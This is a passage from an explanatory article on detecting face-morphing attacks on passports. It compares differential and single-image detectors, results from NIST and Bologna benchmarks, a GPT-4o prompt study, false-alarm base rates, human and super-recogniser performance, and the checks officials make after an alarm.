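| FRGC | Landmark | 29.6% | 0.6% |
| FRGC | Diffusion | 0.6% | 0.3% |

DifFoundMAD's results are strangely uneven. Training on diffusion morphs made it far better on FRGC and far worse on FERET. Either the detector is unstable or the site has listed some results in the wrong rows. Even if the rows are wrong, the older design would have the better result in at least three of the four, because no DifFoundMAD figure except 0.56%, the lower FRGC result, beats any of the older design's. Of the six sets of diffusion morphs that Wizwand lists, the MagFace version has the best result on four and DifFoundMAD on two.

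A face recognition network probably handles morphs from new generators better than a general image model does, because it measures identity, and any successful morph must mix two identities. The general image model may instead respond to traces left by particular generators.

### A chatbot with two photos

In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) showed pairs of photos to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether the second photo was a morph. They took the face pairs from *Towards Zero-Shot Differential Morphing Attack Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Shekhawat, Li and colleagues (2025). Without retraining GPT-4o, they had it write 50 instructions, tried each on photos of ten people, and tested the best one on photos of 40 others.

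GPT-4o missed 70% of 120 morphs with a hand-written instruction and 19% with the best of the 50 instructions. It flagged none of the 40 bona fide pairs with either instruction. Further rounds in which the model revised its own instructions brought no improvement.

GPT-4o missed 23 of the 40 landmark morphs in the test but caught every GAN and diffusion morph. The best-performing instruction was to look for "unnatural transitions, blending artefacts, and texture inconsistencies", which can all be found in a single photo. Ramachandra and Li did not test the model without the trusted photo, so we don't know how much it used that photo. They suggest that detecting landmark morphs would require more attention to identity information, which only the second photo provides. Newer models might do better, but testing them is difficult because the licences and consent terms of the other face collections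 Ramachandra and Li considered did not allow sending the photos to an outside company.

### When the accomplice is the live person

The trusted photo shows the second user at a gate and the accomplice at the passport office. Morphs are harder to detect at the passport office, partly because many contain more of the accomplice. FEI Morph includes morphs with a 30% share of the second user as well as evenly blended ones. If two people's embeddings are 90 degrees apart, an ideal morph with a 30% share of the second user lies only 27 degrees from the accomplice, which is closer than many pairs of photos of the same person.

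Demorphing has a further problem with landmark morphs that blend only the inner face, because they contain nothing from which to rebuild the rest of the second user's head. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers left the accomplice case out of SFDemorpher's training because it made training unstable, but they still tested it. For one landmark method in FEI Morph, the average similarity scores were:

| Comparison with the live photo | Before demorphing | After SFDemorpher |
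| --- | --- | --- |
| Bona fide photo | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Morph, second user is live | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Morph, accomplice is live | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Before demorphing, the accomplice's score is close to an honest applicant's. SFDemorpher widens the gap between the two scores, but it removes less of the accomplice than of the second user. A morph that keeps the accomplice's head looks much like the bona fide photos that the network learned to leave unchanged.

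The results collected in *Face Re-morphing* show the same pattern across methods. These are EERs on the first version of FEI Morph:

| Detector | Second user is live | Accomplice is live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First demorphing method | 2.7% | 16.0% |
| Embedding difference (2020) | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| ACIdA | 2.3% | 10.2% |
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Re-morphing with a diffusion model | 1.0% | 9.9% |

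The figures come from different papers, whose test pairs may not match exactly, but the accomplice column is worse in every row. ACIdA and the detector by Liu and colleagues do comparatively well in accomplice cases because they also look for blending traces in the document photo. ACIdA first estimates whether the trusted photo shows a genuine holder, an accomplice or a second user, then combines identity evidence with these traces.

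An EER of 8% or 10% would still be too high for a passport office. With the threshold set to miss 1% of the accomplices' morphs, the detector by Liu and colleagues wrongly flagged 28% of bona fide photos, and re-morphing with a diffusion model wrongly flagged 72%. On version 2 of the same set, Wizwand's *fei morph* lists a best EER of 0.2% with the second user live and 5.3% with the accomplice live. Differential detection therefore works better at the gate, after the state has issued the passport, than at the office, where it could have prevented the fraud.

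### Lookalikes and ten-year-old passports

Morphs are harder to detect at both places when the two people look alike. An ideal morph of two people 60 degrees apart scores 0.87 with each of them, the same as a genuine photo that has drifted by 30 degrees. A morph of strangers 90 degrees apart scores only 0.71. Demorphing also works less well on lookalikes, because the hidden face resembles the live one and even a perfect reconstruction gets a fairly high score. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers therefore included lookalikes in SFDemorpher's training, choosing synthetic pairs whose similarity was close to the match threshold.

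Ageing can make honest travellers look like users of a morph, because both ageing and morphing reduce the similarity between the document photo and the live face. Suppose an honest traveller with a nine-year-old passport scores 0.65 against their own photo. Another person travels on a new morph. They would score 0.95 against a recent photo of themselves, so they score about 0.95 × 0.71 = 0.67 against an ideal morph of their face and a stranger's. Any threshold on the similarity score alone that stops the morph user also stops the honest traveller.

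The direction of the difference could in principle separate ageing from morphing, because ageing changes many faces in similar ways, while a morph shifts the embedding towards one particular other person. A classifier can learn this only from pairs of photos taken years apart, but the usual test sets have none. The live photos in FRLL differ from the document photos in expression, those in FEI Morph in expression and lighting, and those in HNU-FM in expression and in what covers the face. EERs below 1% on these sets are evidence about detecting morphs in recent photos, but the rate of false alarms would probably be much higher for a passport near the end of its ten years.

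### Video from the gate

A gate camera can film a traveller walking up, so a detector can compare the document photo with many frames. Some frames will be blurred or badly lit, or show the face turned to one side. If the errors were independent from frame to frame, averaging over nine frames would cut the random error to a third (1/√9). Real frames share the same light and camera, so the gain is smaller. Averaging can't reduce the error from ageing, because the traveller is the same age in every frame.

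A competition for video-based detection at the 2026 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) received 24 valid entries, according to Biometric Update, which called the results promising but gave no error rates. Di Domenico said the field needs more large datasets.

Working gates could supply such data, but filming real travellers raises privacy concerns, and a detector that keeps learning from new photos tends to forget what it learned before. At the same workshop, Guido Borghi of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia described a way around both problems, in which each site trains the detector on its own data, deletes the data and passes on only the updated model.

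## What independent tests of detectors show

Researchers usually test their own detectors on public photo collections that other groups have used for years. In an independent test, developers submit their software and someone else runs it on photos the developers have never seen. NIST in the United States and the University of Bologna in Italy both run such tests continuously for morph detectors. Detectors tend to do much worse in NIST's tests than in research papers, partly because NIST allows very few false alarms and counts them on about a million genuine photos.

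### How NIST runs its test

NIST opened the test now called FATE MORPH in June 2018, and developers anywhere can enter for free. Ngan and Grother explain that NIST withholds the test photos from developers. Some of the morphs were made with public-domain methods and others with methods NIST doesn't disclose. Developers therefore can't tune a detector to the test set, and the results show how well it detects unfamiliar kinds of morph.

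Developers can enter single-image detectors, differential detectors or recognition software meant to resist morphs. NIST has since added a demorphing track.

The morphs fall into three tiers of quality. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, gave these sizes:

| Tier | How people made the morphs | Number of morphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, low quality | Free online tools, which leave flaws that people can see | 1,183 |
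| 2, automated | Methods from academic research, which produce morphs in bulk | 171 to 12,752 in each of the main sets |
| 3, high quality | Mostly commercial software and work by hand | 323 manual morphs, 108 from the University of Lincoln, 61 printed and scanned |

NIST measures false alarms by running detectors on 1,047,389 police mugshots. For differential detectors, it also has 871,984 visa photos, each paired with a webcam picture of the same person. Attendants took the webcam pictures in a hurry, so heads tilt and furniture shows in the background, as might happen at a border.

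These sets have to be large because NIST now ranks detectors by the share of morphs they miss at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. That rate means about 3,100 false alarms on the mugshots, enough to measure it precisely.

### The first results, in 2019 and 2020

By September 2019 NIST had five detectors from three universities: Hochschule Darmstadt in Germany, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and Bologna. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) MORPH*, reported how many morphs each one missed at a false-alarm rate of 1%. NTNU's detector had no result at that setting. For the other four, the missed-morph rates on three of the sets were:

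| Detector | Online tool | Bologna's morphing method | Manual morphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darmstadt, skin texture | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Darmstadt, camera noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bologna | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Darmstadt, differential | 100% | not tested | 100% |

All four detectors missed every manual morph they processed. NIST excluded processing failures from these rates. The differential detector failed to process 65% of the manual morphs, and the camera-noise detector failed to process 29% of the mugshots.

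The crude morphs from the online tool were no easier to detect. Even at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the four detectors missed at least 90% of them. A person could see the flaws, but the detectors apparently relied on other traces. The pictures' small size, 300 by 400 pixels, may also have removed some of the detail the detectors needed.

The University of Bologna's detector did well on one set of morphs, which had been made with a method developed at the same university. On the other automated sets, it missed 90% or more of the morphs. Ngan and colleagues took this as evidence that developers can design a detector for one morphing process. The same pattern has appeared in NIST's single-image results ever since.

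Bologna's detector also lost much of this advantage on printed photos. NIST printed and scanned some of the morphs that the detector had caught as digital files, and the detector then missed 49% of them at its developer's own threshold. The other three single-image detectors missed few of the scanned morphs, but only because they flagged most photos, including 54% to 100% of the genuine scanned ones.

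Darmstadt then entered a differential detector based on ArcFace embeddings, which Scherhag and colleagues had published in 2020. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it missed between 2% and 16% of morphs, depending on the set, far fewer than any single-image detector did. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed all of them.

The share of morphs missed probably jumped from 16% to 100% because of how the detector scored some genuine pairs. Suppose a detector gives its highest possible score, 1.00, to 2% of genuine pairs, perhaps because the two photos were taken years apart or one is very poor. Any threshold up to 1.00 then flags at least 2% of honest people, and any higher threshold flags nobody. The detector can get below 1% false alarms only by never raising an alarm, so it misses every morph.

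The 2020 tables also show that a detector's false alarm rate at a fixed threshold can vary widely between sets of photos. At the threshold Darmstadt had set in advance, the detector flagged 2% of genuine pairs from the portraits behind four of the automated sets, but 30% of those from the visa and webcam photos, 38% from the mugshots and 41% from the portraits behind the manual morphs. A laboratory that tested the detector only on the first group would have expected a false alarm rate of 2% at a border, when the actual rate might have been 30%.

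Image size has a similar effect on single-image detectors. Ngan and colleagues made nearly 20,000 morphs and shrank them to several resolutions. Some detectors made fewer errors on larger pictures, but improved little once the eyes were more than 600 pixels apart. An office that sets its detection threshold using large pictures and then receives small ones should expect more false alarms, or more missed morphs in the reverse case.

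### Companies enter the test

For two years after the first report, little changed at the strict setting. In September 2021, 17 of 19 detectors still missed every manual morph at a false-alarm rate of 1%. By November 2022, Ngan and colleagues had one clear exception. These are the missed-morph rates on the same 323 manual morphs, with each developer's best detector of each type:

| Developer | Type of detector | Morphs missed at 1% false alarms |
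| --- | --- | --- |
| secunet, a German security company | Differential | 35.7% |
| University of Coimbra | Single-image | 95.4% |
| University of Coimbra | Differential | 97.5% |
| West Virginia University | Single-image | 97.5% |
| NTNU | Single-image | 98.5% |
| Hochschule Darmstadt | Both | 100% |
| University of Bologna | Single-image | 100% |

secunet was the only company in the test at the time. Its earlier version had missed all the manual morphs, so the improvement came within a single developer's work. With only 323 morphs, the 35.7% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, which hardly matters next to the 95% of its nearest rival.

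Secunet's detector also did worst on the manual morphs. Across NIST's sets, it missed between 9% and 36% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At 0.1% it missed all of them, failing as abruptly as the Darmstadt detector but at a false-alarm rate ten times lower.

More commercial developers and research institutes have entered since. *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, a talk by Grother in May 2025, gives two examples of the state of the art, a single-image detector from Idemia, a French identity company, and a newer differential detector from secunet. Idemia's detector had very low error rates on known types of morph but poor accuracy on types that were new to it. secunet's detected four out of five morphs at a false-alarm rate of one in 200, and its results varied less between types of morph.

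Other recent entries on NIST's list come from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Germany and Vision-Box, a supplier of border technology. secunet submitted another version in January 2026. NIST also publishes how long each detector takes, which matters when travellers are queuing at a gate.

NIST reported in August 2025 that single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1% if their developers had trained them on morphs made with the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the share caught could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% of morphs, whether or not the morphing software was open-source.

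The 72% is more useful to a border agency than the 100%, because the agency can't know in advance which generator a morph will come from. Suppose a single-image detector catches 100% of morphs from a familiar generator and 40% from an unfamiliar one. If an office received equal numbers of each, the detector would catch 70% overall. If all the morphs came from unfamiliar generators, it would catch 40% or less.

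In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that would catch roughly 72% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, according to Biometric Update. This looks like a small gain over the 64% of the manual morphs that secunet's detector caught in 2022, and no gain over the range from 2025. But NIST keeps adding harder test material, recently including morphs from two diffusion methods, so detectors may have improved more than these figures show. A fair comparison would need to test old and new detectors on the same morphs at the same setting.

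### The Bologna platform and SOTAMD

The University of Bologna's Biometric System Laboratory (BioLab) runs an online platform that tests detectors uploaded by developers. BioLab's *Single-image Morph Attack Detection* describes thirteen benchmarks for single-image detectors, plus a small practice set. Participants must wait 15 days before submitting to the same benchmark again, which makes it harder to tune a detector by trial and error. The platform accepts software packaged for NIST's test, so developers can submit the same package to both.

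Several of the benchmarks come from SOTAMD, a European project on morph detection. Darmstadt, NTNU and the University of Twente in the Netherlands photographed volunteers. Those three institutions and Bologna made morphs with their own methods and retouched many by hand. The single-image version has 300 bona fide photos and 2,045 morphs as digital files, plus 1,096 bona fide photos and 3,703 morphs that the project printed and scanned.

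A later EU project, iMARS, added larger sets. One has 25,200 morphs from 16 methods. BioLab also offers a "hard" version with only the 6,522 morphs (about 26%) that three commercial recognition products matched to all ten comparison photos of each of the two people. A detector's result on this version therefore applies to the morphs that matter most at a gate. In a second set, with 12 methods and four comparison photos per person, 15% of the morphs qualified as hard.

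One published result shows how much a single average can conceal. BioLab's *Result of algorithm MagFace 1 on DMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0* covers a differential detector of the 2020 design, with MagFace in place of ArcFace, on the printed and scanned photos. It made 10,960 genuine comparisons and 55,530 with morphs. These are its EERs:

| Part of the test | EER |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 4.8% |
| Morphs with a 30% share of one person | 3.7% |
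| Evenly blended morphs | 5.3% |
| People aged 18 to 35 | 2.7% |
| People aged 36 to 55 | 6.0% |
| People aged 56 to 75 | 8.2% |
| Photos taken at NTNU | 1.7% |
| Photos taken at Darmstadt | 3.0% |
| Photos taken at Twente | 8.8% |
| Morphs that two commercial recognition products accepted | 5.1% |
| Morphs that at least one of them rejected | 4.2% |

The detector did about three times worse on the oldest group than on the youngest, and about five times worse on Twente's photos than on NTNU's. These differences may share a cause, for example if Twente recruited older volunteers. Morphs made with Twente's method were also the hardest to detect, with an EER of 9.0% compared with 2.8% to 5.5% for the other four methods, and Twente may have made them mostly from its own photos.

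The rate also varied by ethnic group, from 0.6% for East Asian faces to 5.6% for African faces. The East Asian figure is based on only 530 genuine comparisons, apparently from far fewer people, since the platform seems to have compared each photo with about ten others. These results are weak evidence about any group at large, but they are a good reason for a border agency to test detectors on its own travellers.

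### Where the two tests agree

Both tests suggest that differential detectors perform fairly evenly across morphing methods. The MagFace detector's EER stayed below 10% on all five methods in SOTAMD, and secunet's detector caught most of the morphs in every NIST set in 2022. Both also suggest that more convincing morphs are harder to detect, though not hugely harder for a good differential detector. Both show that a change of camera and setting can matter more than a change of morphing method. Examples are the gap between results on Twente's and NTNU's photos on the Bologna platform, and the Darmstadt detector's false alarm rate in NIST's test, which ranged from 2% to 41%.

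The iMARS and NIST results on single-image detection seem at first to disagree. Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform, image quality research results encouraging* reported in November 2024 that six iMARS partners had submitted 34 single-image detectors. Matteo Ferrara of the University of Bologna said that on every benchmark the partners had met the project's target of a false-alarm rate below 8% with no more than 10% of morphs missed. Four partners had also submitted ten differential detectors and met a target of 6%. Meanwhile, NIST was finding that single-image detectors failed on unfamiliar morphs.

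The conflict is smaller than it looks. An 8% false-alarm rate is eight times what NIST allowed in its first report and 27 times what it allows now. NIST's figures from 2019 and 2020 show how much easier detection becomes when more false alarms are tolerated. The iMARS partners may also have known, or trained on, some of the morphing methods behind the benchmarks, while NIST deliberately keeps some methods secret. With 34 entries, "every benchmark" could also mean that different detectors met the target on different benchmarks, rather than one meeting it on all of them.

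NIST fixes the false-alarm rate and reports the share of morphs missed, while Bologna fixes the share of morphs missed at 10%, 5% or 1% and reports the false-alarm rate. NIST's approach suits an agency that knows how many alarms its staff can handle, and Bologna's suits one that has decided how much fraud it can tolerate.

Bologna would need many more genuine photos to adopt NIST's setting for single-image detectors. Several of its sets have 300, so one false alarm makes the false alarm rate 0.33%. If a single-image detector cannot process a photo, Bologna counts the photo as flagged, whereas NIST's early reports left it out and listed the failures separately. Bologna's rule is closer to what would happen in an office, where somebody has to deal with a photo the software can't read.

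The MagFace detector had an EER of 4.8% in Bologna. A Darmstadt entry in NIST's 2022 table, probably closely related and apparently also built on MagFace, missed all 323 manual morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both results can be right, because the EER is measured at a much looser setting, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%.

### Seven morphs and a thousand false alarms

NIST insists on low false-alarm rates because most travellers are honest. Nobody knows how common morphs are. Grother guesses that attackers of every kind might make up 0.01% or 0.1% of a biometric system's users, and only some of them would use morphs. If the lower figure were right and all of these attackers used morphs, there would be ten among 100,000 travellers.

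The detector in Ngan's example catches 72% of the ten, or about seven. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990 travellers, or about 1,000 people. The share of alarms that are real is

share = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the share of travellers with morphs, d the share of morphs that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate. With p = 0.0001, d = 0.72 and f = 0.01, the share is 0.7%, or one alarm in 140. The same sum for the other published settings gives:

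| Setting | Morphs found, of 10 | False alarms | Real alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ngan's example, 2026 (72% caught, 1% false alarms) | 7 | 1,000 | 1 in 140 |
| secunet's detector, 2025 (80% caught, 0.5% false alarms) | 8 | 500 | 1 in 64 |
| iMARS target, differential (90% caught, 6% false alarms) | 9 | 6,000 | 1 in 670 |
| iMARS target, single-image (90% caught, 8% false alarms) | 9 | 8,000 | 1 in 890 |

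A detector that only just met the iMARS targets would find one or two more morphs than the others in the table, but it would also raise thousands more false alarms. If morphs were ten times as common in Ngan's example, at 0.1% of travellers, one alarm in 15 would be real, and a team of specialists might consider the alarms worth checking.

At the lower prevalence, a detector that still caught 72% of morphs would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.007%, or one in 14,000, for half its alarms to be real. In 2022, the best detector in NIST's test missed every morph at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Better versions have followed, but NIST now ranks detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which is about 40 times the rate needed.

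### Are detectors ready for a trial?

NIST thinks some detectors are ready for a pilot. Ngan said in 2025 that certain detectors "could be useful in detecting morphs in real-world operational situations", and in 2026 she suggested running them "behind the scenes". Nobody would stop a traveller because of an alarm, but staff would later investigate whether the flagged photos were morphs. In a talk, Grother called the detectors' readiness for a pilot an "informed assumption" and said a pilot should establish whether detection brings any benefit and how common morphs are.

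Grother also says that detectors need false-alarm rates below 1%. The rate in Ngan's example is exactly 1%, and the iMARS targets are well above that. More false alarms are acceptable in a background trial than at a working gate, because they take up staff time but don't delay passengers. If an investigator needed ten minutes per alarm, the 1,000 false alarms from 100,000 travellers would take about 170 hours, roughly a month's work for one person.

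The trial depends on investigators who can tell a morph from a false alarm and who check every flagged photo, because the number of alarms would not show whether any morphs were present. Without any morphs, the detector would raise about 1,000 alarms, and chance would move that total by about 30 in either direction. Seven extra alarms from real morphs would be too few to distinguish from that variation.

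If they can, even a trial that finds no morphs would be informative. If ten of 100,000 travellers used morphs, a detector that catches 72% of morphs would be very unlikely to miss all ten. If investigators confirmed no morphs, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true rate was no more than about four per 100,000 travellers. Detector tests can't measure that rate, because the testers choose how many morphs to include.

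The estimate would hold only for morphs like those NIST used to measure the 72%. Differential detectors do worse on morphs of people who look alike, so if most real morphs are of this kind, a trial could find few of them and make the fraud look rarer than it is.

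## What passport offices and border officers can do

Staff have to examine the photos that a detector flags, and an office without a detector relies on staff alone. In about ten years of studies, people have mostly been poor at recognising morphs. NIST's August 2025 guidance therefore gives officials a series of checks that depend less on spotting morphs by eye. Its preferred approach is for authorities to control the photography so that morphs never reach officials.

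### What people notice

In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (2017), Robertson, Kramer and Burton asked 28 volunteers at a British university to act as passport inspectors. The volunteers, who had not been told about morphs, compared a traveller's photo with one in a passport frame. They accepted 91% of genuine photos, 8% of photos of a different person and 68% of morphs that blended two people equally.

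A second group of 42 volunteers first read a short explanation of morphing that advised them to look for "the ghost outline of another face". They could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch", and accepted only 21% of the even blends as matches. Individual volunteers spotted between 14% and 100% of these morphs.

In *Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018), practice with feedback helped people spot morphs slightly more than tips alone. Eighty people picked manipulated photos out of sets of ten. At first they found 48% of the morphs and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the genuine photos. Half of them then read tips and found 71%. The other half read the tips and also practised on 20 pairs of photos, and they found 79%. Both halves now flagged 7% of the genuine photos. The practice helped only those who had done badly at first.

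Robertson sounded less hopeful at the workshop in May 2026. According to Biometric Update, he said that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of 50/50 blends and that explaining morphs to them improved their results by only 10 percent. The two-thirds figure matches the 2017 experiment, but in that experiment the explanation cut acceptance by 47 percentage points. Robertson may have used other data, or Biometric Update may have mixed up two studies.

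The quality of the morphs probably explains why training seems to help in some experiments and not in others. The morphs in both Robertson experiments had visible flaws, and the tips described those flaws. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks: Investigating detection with humans and computers*, repeated the 2018 experiment with carefully retouched morphs and new tips to suit them. Neither the tips nor the practice improved the results. During practice, participants chose the morph from a pair 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

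Kramer and colleagues also tested people face to face. Forty-seven students approached 1,410 strangers on a university campus, showed each one a passport-sized print and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The strangers then read a sheet of tips and said whether they thought the print was a morph.

| Photo on the print | Accepted as the student | Called a morph after reading the tips |
| --- | --- | --- |
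| The student | 83% | 36% |
| Morph of the student and a similar-looking person | 49% | 64% |
| The similar-looking person | 16% | 44% |

Only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph mentioned any kind of computer manipulation before they read the tips. The tips helped them find morphs, but a border officer who judged photos this way would stop more than a third of honest travellers. Most of the morphs resembled one of the two people in them more than the other. Only one of 19 pairs of students who presented the same morph had equal acceptance rates.

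### Professionals

*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of people whose job includes checking identities. In it, 469 participants from more than 40 countries judged pairs of photos, and 410 judged single photos. A separate group of 103 students judged only pairs. The researchers made morphs from photos of 48 people, retouched the morphs by hand and used pictures from a real border gate as the trusted photos.

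Accuracy here is the average of the share of morphs a person catches and the share of genuine photos they pass, so guessing scores 50%. Overall, people averaged 64% on pairs of photos and 59% on single photos.

| Profession | People judging pairs | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on single photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 73% | 65% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 69% | 63% |
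| Document examiners, third line | 30 | 66% | 62% |
| Border guards | 30 | 65% | 55% |
| Other | 84 | 65% | 55% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 150 | 63% | 57% |
| ID experts | 53 | 63% | 57% |
| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 61% | 58% |
| Students | 103 | 57% | not tested |

The figures for border guards and for "other" are identical to two decimal places in both columns, so one row is probably a copying error. *Man vs Machine* (2026), from the EU-funded research project EINSTEIN, nevertheless gives border guards' accuracy as 64.7%. That number is unreliable, although the neighbouring rows make it unlikely that guards do much better.

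Face comparison experts, who examine faces for a living, were the only group with a clear advantage, but their accuracy on pairs ranged from 24% to 99.5%. Twelve of the 44 scored above 90%. Years of training in comparing faces made no significant difference across the whole group. People with no training averaged 62.8%, and people with more than five years averaged 62.5%.

In the test by Godage and colleagues, accuracy on pairs rose from 58% in the first hundred to 69% in the fourth. Løvåsdal, who advises Norway's police directorate, sees this as a sign that training helps. A presentation published by ICAO (2025) also lists as a key finding that training "reduces error rates significantly". But participants saw their scores during the test and the same 48 faces recurred, so part of the improvement may have come from learning those faces. Kramer and colleagues, who used 20 practice pairs and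 different faces, found no improvement.

Godage and colleagues ran detectors on the same material. Darmstadt's differential detector, which compares embeddings, missed none of the digital morphs and flagged 4% of the genuine photos. People missed 35% to 39% of the morphs, depending on how the researchers processed them. An older texture-based detector flagged every photo, so a poor detector can be worse than an untrained person. On single photos the detectors' lead was smaller, at 57% to 73% accuracy against 54% to 58% for people.

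Human examiners can still help when a detector is unsure. In the research that EINSTEIN describes, the algorithm's score settles the case when it is clearly high or low, and an examiner decides the cases in between. This combination can do better than either alone. It also leaves examiners fewer photos to check, which matters because most people can't sustain 15 seconds of close attention for every traveller.

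### Staffing checks with super-recognisers

Because training produced weak results, Robertson proposes staffing front-line border checks with super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to remember and compare faces.

The best evidence that super-recognisers are better at spotting manipulated faces comes from *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces* (Davis, Robertson and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 89 super-recognisers and 92 people with typical face recognition ability saw each pair of photos for 15 seconds and judged whether the second photo was genuine. The super-recognisers did significantly better, both when half of the 60 suspect photos were manipulated and when a quarter were.

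Morphs made up only part of this test. The first task had 15 morphs, ten retouched photos and five face swaps, while the second had seven morphs. The published comparison combines results for all the manipulations. Busch says in NTNU's *They never forget a face* that super-recognisers were also better at detecting the morphs and at correctly accepting genuine photos.

Skill at matching faces only partly predicts skill at spotting morphs. In the 2017 experiment, people who were better at seeing that two photos showed different people also spotted more morphs, but the correlation was 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. Some participants matched ordinary faces perfectly and still missed most morphs. Davis and colleagues could explain just over 20% of the variation using face tests, self-rated ability and response times together.

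Super-recognisers' advantage probably depends on having a second photo, because their skill is in recognising whose face is in a picture, which is a different task from finding traces of manipulation. On faces generated entirely by AI, super-recognisers scored 57.3% and typical people 50.7%, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. Super-recognisers would therefore be most useful at border desks or on passport renewals. There is less reason to expect much from them on first applications, where the office has no other photo for comparison.

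NTNU estimates that only about 2% of people are super-recognisers, so a border force of 300 would have about six, perhaps one or two on each shift. They could review alarms for a whole airport but could not staff every desk. Police forces can find super-recognisers among their existing staff, though. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026) drew on the whole Berlin police force of about 18,000 officers. Officers who met laboratory criteria for super-recognisers also did better as a group at matching faces in real police material, but the study did not test morphs.

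Løvåsdal suggests in the NTNU article that the most promising role for super-recognisers in the Norwegian police may be as mentors. She wants to learn what they look at and use it to improve training, and she expects the police will eventually have to consider testing job applicants for the ability. A cheaper measure is to have two people decide together. Flack (2023) found in *Improving face morph detection with the pairs training effect* that pairs detected morphs more accurately than individuals, and that the weaker partner kept the benefit when later working alone.

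### How sensitive to make the alarm

Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the alarm threshold according to the risk of morph fraud. If the risk is low, the agency chooses a high threshold so that few honest people set off an alarm. If the risk is higher, it lowers the threshold and accepts that it will need more investigators.

Morph detection is harder to set up at an automated gate than at a passport office because the gate already turns away some honest travellers. If face verification wrongly rejects 3% of them and the detector flags another 1%, the gate sends 4% to an officer, a third more than before. Ngan and Grother mention making the face match slightly less strict to compensate. That would send fewer honest travellers to an officer, but it would also let in more lookalikes and make it easier for any morph the detector misses to pass. An agency would have to test both settings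 together to know whether it had gained anything.

Another suggestion is to treat passports differently by issuing country. A border gate could skip the morph check for citizens of countries that photograph passport applicants in person. If half of the passports came from such countries, the gate would raise about half as many false alarms. This is only safe if the gate also checks the date of issue, because a country may have started taking photographs in person recently, and its older passports would still be valid.

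### After an alarm on a single photo

At a passport office, an alarm usually concerns a photo submitted with an application. Ngan and Grother suggest first looking closely at the irises, nostrils, lips, eyebrows and skin, where blending often leaves flaws. If the applicant sent a digital file, staff can also read the data saved with it and ask about a capture date or place that contradicts the application.

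For a renewal, the office can retrieve every earlier photo filed under the applicant's name and compare each with the new one, using face verification, a differential detector and visual inspection. Several old photos are better than one because any single photo might itself be a morph or a bad likeness.

If the suspicion remains, the office rejects the application, keeps the photos and papers as evidence of possible fraud, and asks for a new photo from a trusted source. It may require the applicant to come in to have the photo taken. Ngan and Grother concede that this can be costly and inconvenient, but unlike further investigation, it gives the office a usable photo without anyone having to prove that the first one was a morph.

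They also describe an agency that combines four checks on every application photo. It searches the photo against the whole database, compares it with the applicant's earlier photos, and runs both types of detector. If all of them point to a morph, the agency requires a photo taken in person.

Flagging an applicant only when two checks agree reduces false alarms but also lets more morphs through. If the checks were independent, and each flagged 5% of honest applicants and 80% of morphs, only 0.25% of honest applicants and 64% of morphs would be flagged by both. Real checks are not independent. An old or poor earlier photo lowers the score in every comparison that uses it, so false alarms would fall by less than this calculation suggests.

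### After an alarm at the border

When a differential detector raises an alarm at a gate, the officer can examine the traveller as well as the photo. Ngan and Grother recommend sending the traveller to a second inspection, away from the queue. Officers examine the passport photo for flaws, then compare it with the traveller's face feature by feature.

A morphed passport photo may show a scar above the lip that came from the accomplice and that the traveller doesn't have. Or the traveller may have several prominent moles that are missing from the photo. Ears are also useful if both photos show them. None of these signs is conclusive, since people acquire scars, have moles removed and wear make-up.

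The officer also takes a new photo in good light. If the detector raises no alarm on this photo, the first alarm may have come from a poor gate picture or some similar cause. Face verification then gives three scores, which might look like this for an invented traveller:

| Comparison | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Passport photo and gate photo | 0.52 |
| Passport photo and new photo | 0.58 |
| Gate photo and new photo | 0.95 |

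The order of the scores is normal, because two photos taken on the same day nearly always match best and the gate photo is usually worse than the new one. Whether 0.58 is too low depends on the passport's age. If the passport is a year old and the agency's own travellers typically score above 0.80 after a year, a morph is a serious possibility. If it is nine years old, ageing could explain the same score. Ngan and Grother therefore want agencies to collect scores from their own cameras and travellers, since a range measured elsewhere may not apply.

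Some passports also hold fingerprints or iris images. Officials often collect these in person, so an applicant has much less opportunity to manipulate them. A border officer can compare the traveller's fingerprints with those on the chip. The prints on the chip are the accomplice's, so the second user's will not match, however good the morph is. This is the most decisive border check for passports that contain fingerprints. But only the face image is mandatory, and many travellers carry a passport without fingerprints.

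### Searching the photo against all past applicants

Many passport agencies already search new photos against their whole database to catch people who apply under two names. Ngan and Grother, drawing on a 2022 NIST study, describe how the same search can reveal a morph. A genuine photo should match one person's record very closely or match nobody, while a morph tends to match somebody with a high but lower score.

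| Application | Honest photo | Morph |
| --- | --- | --- |
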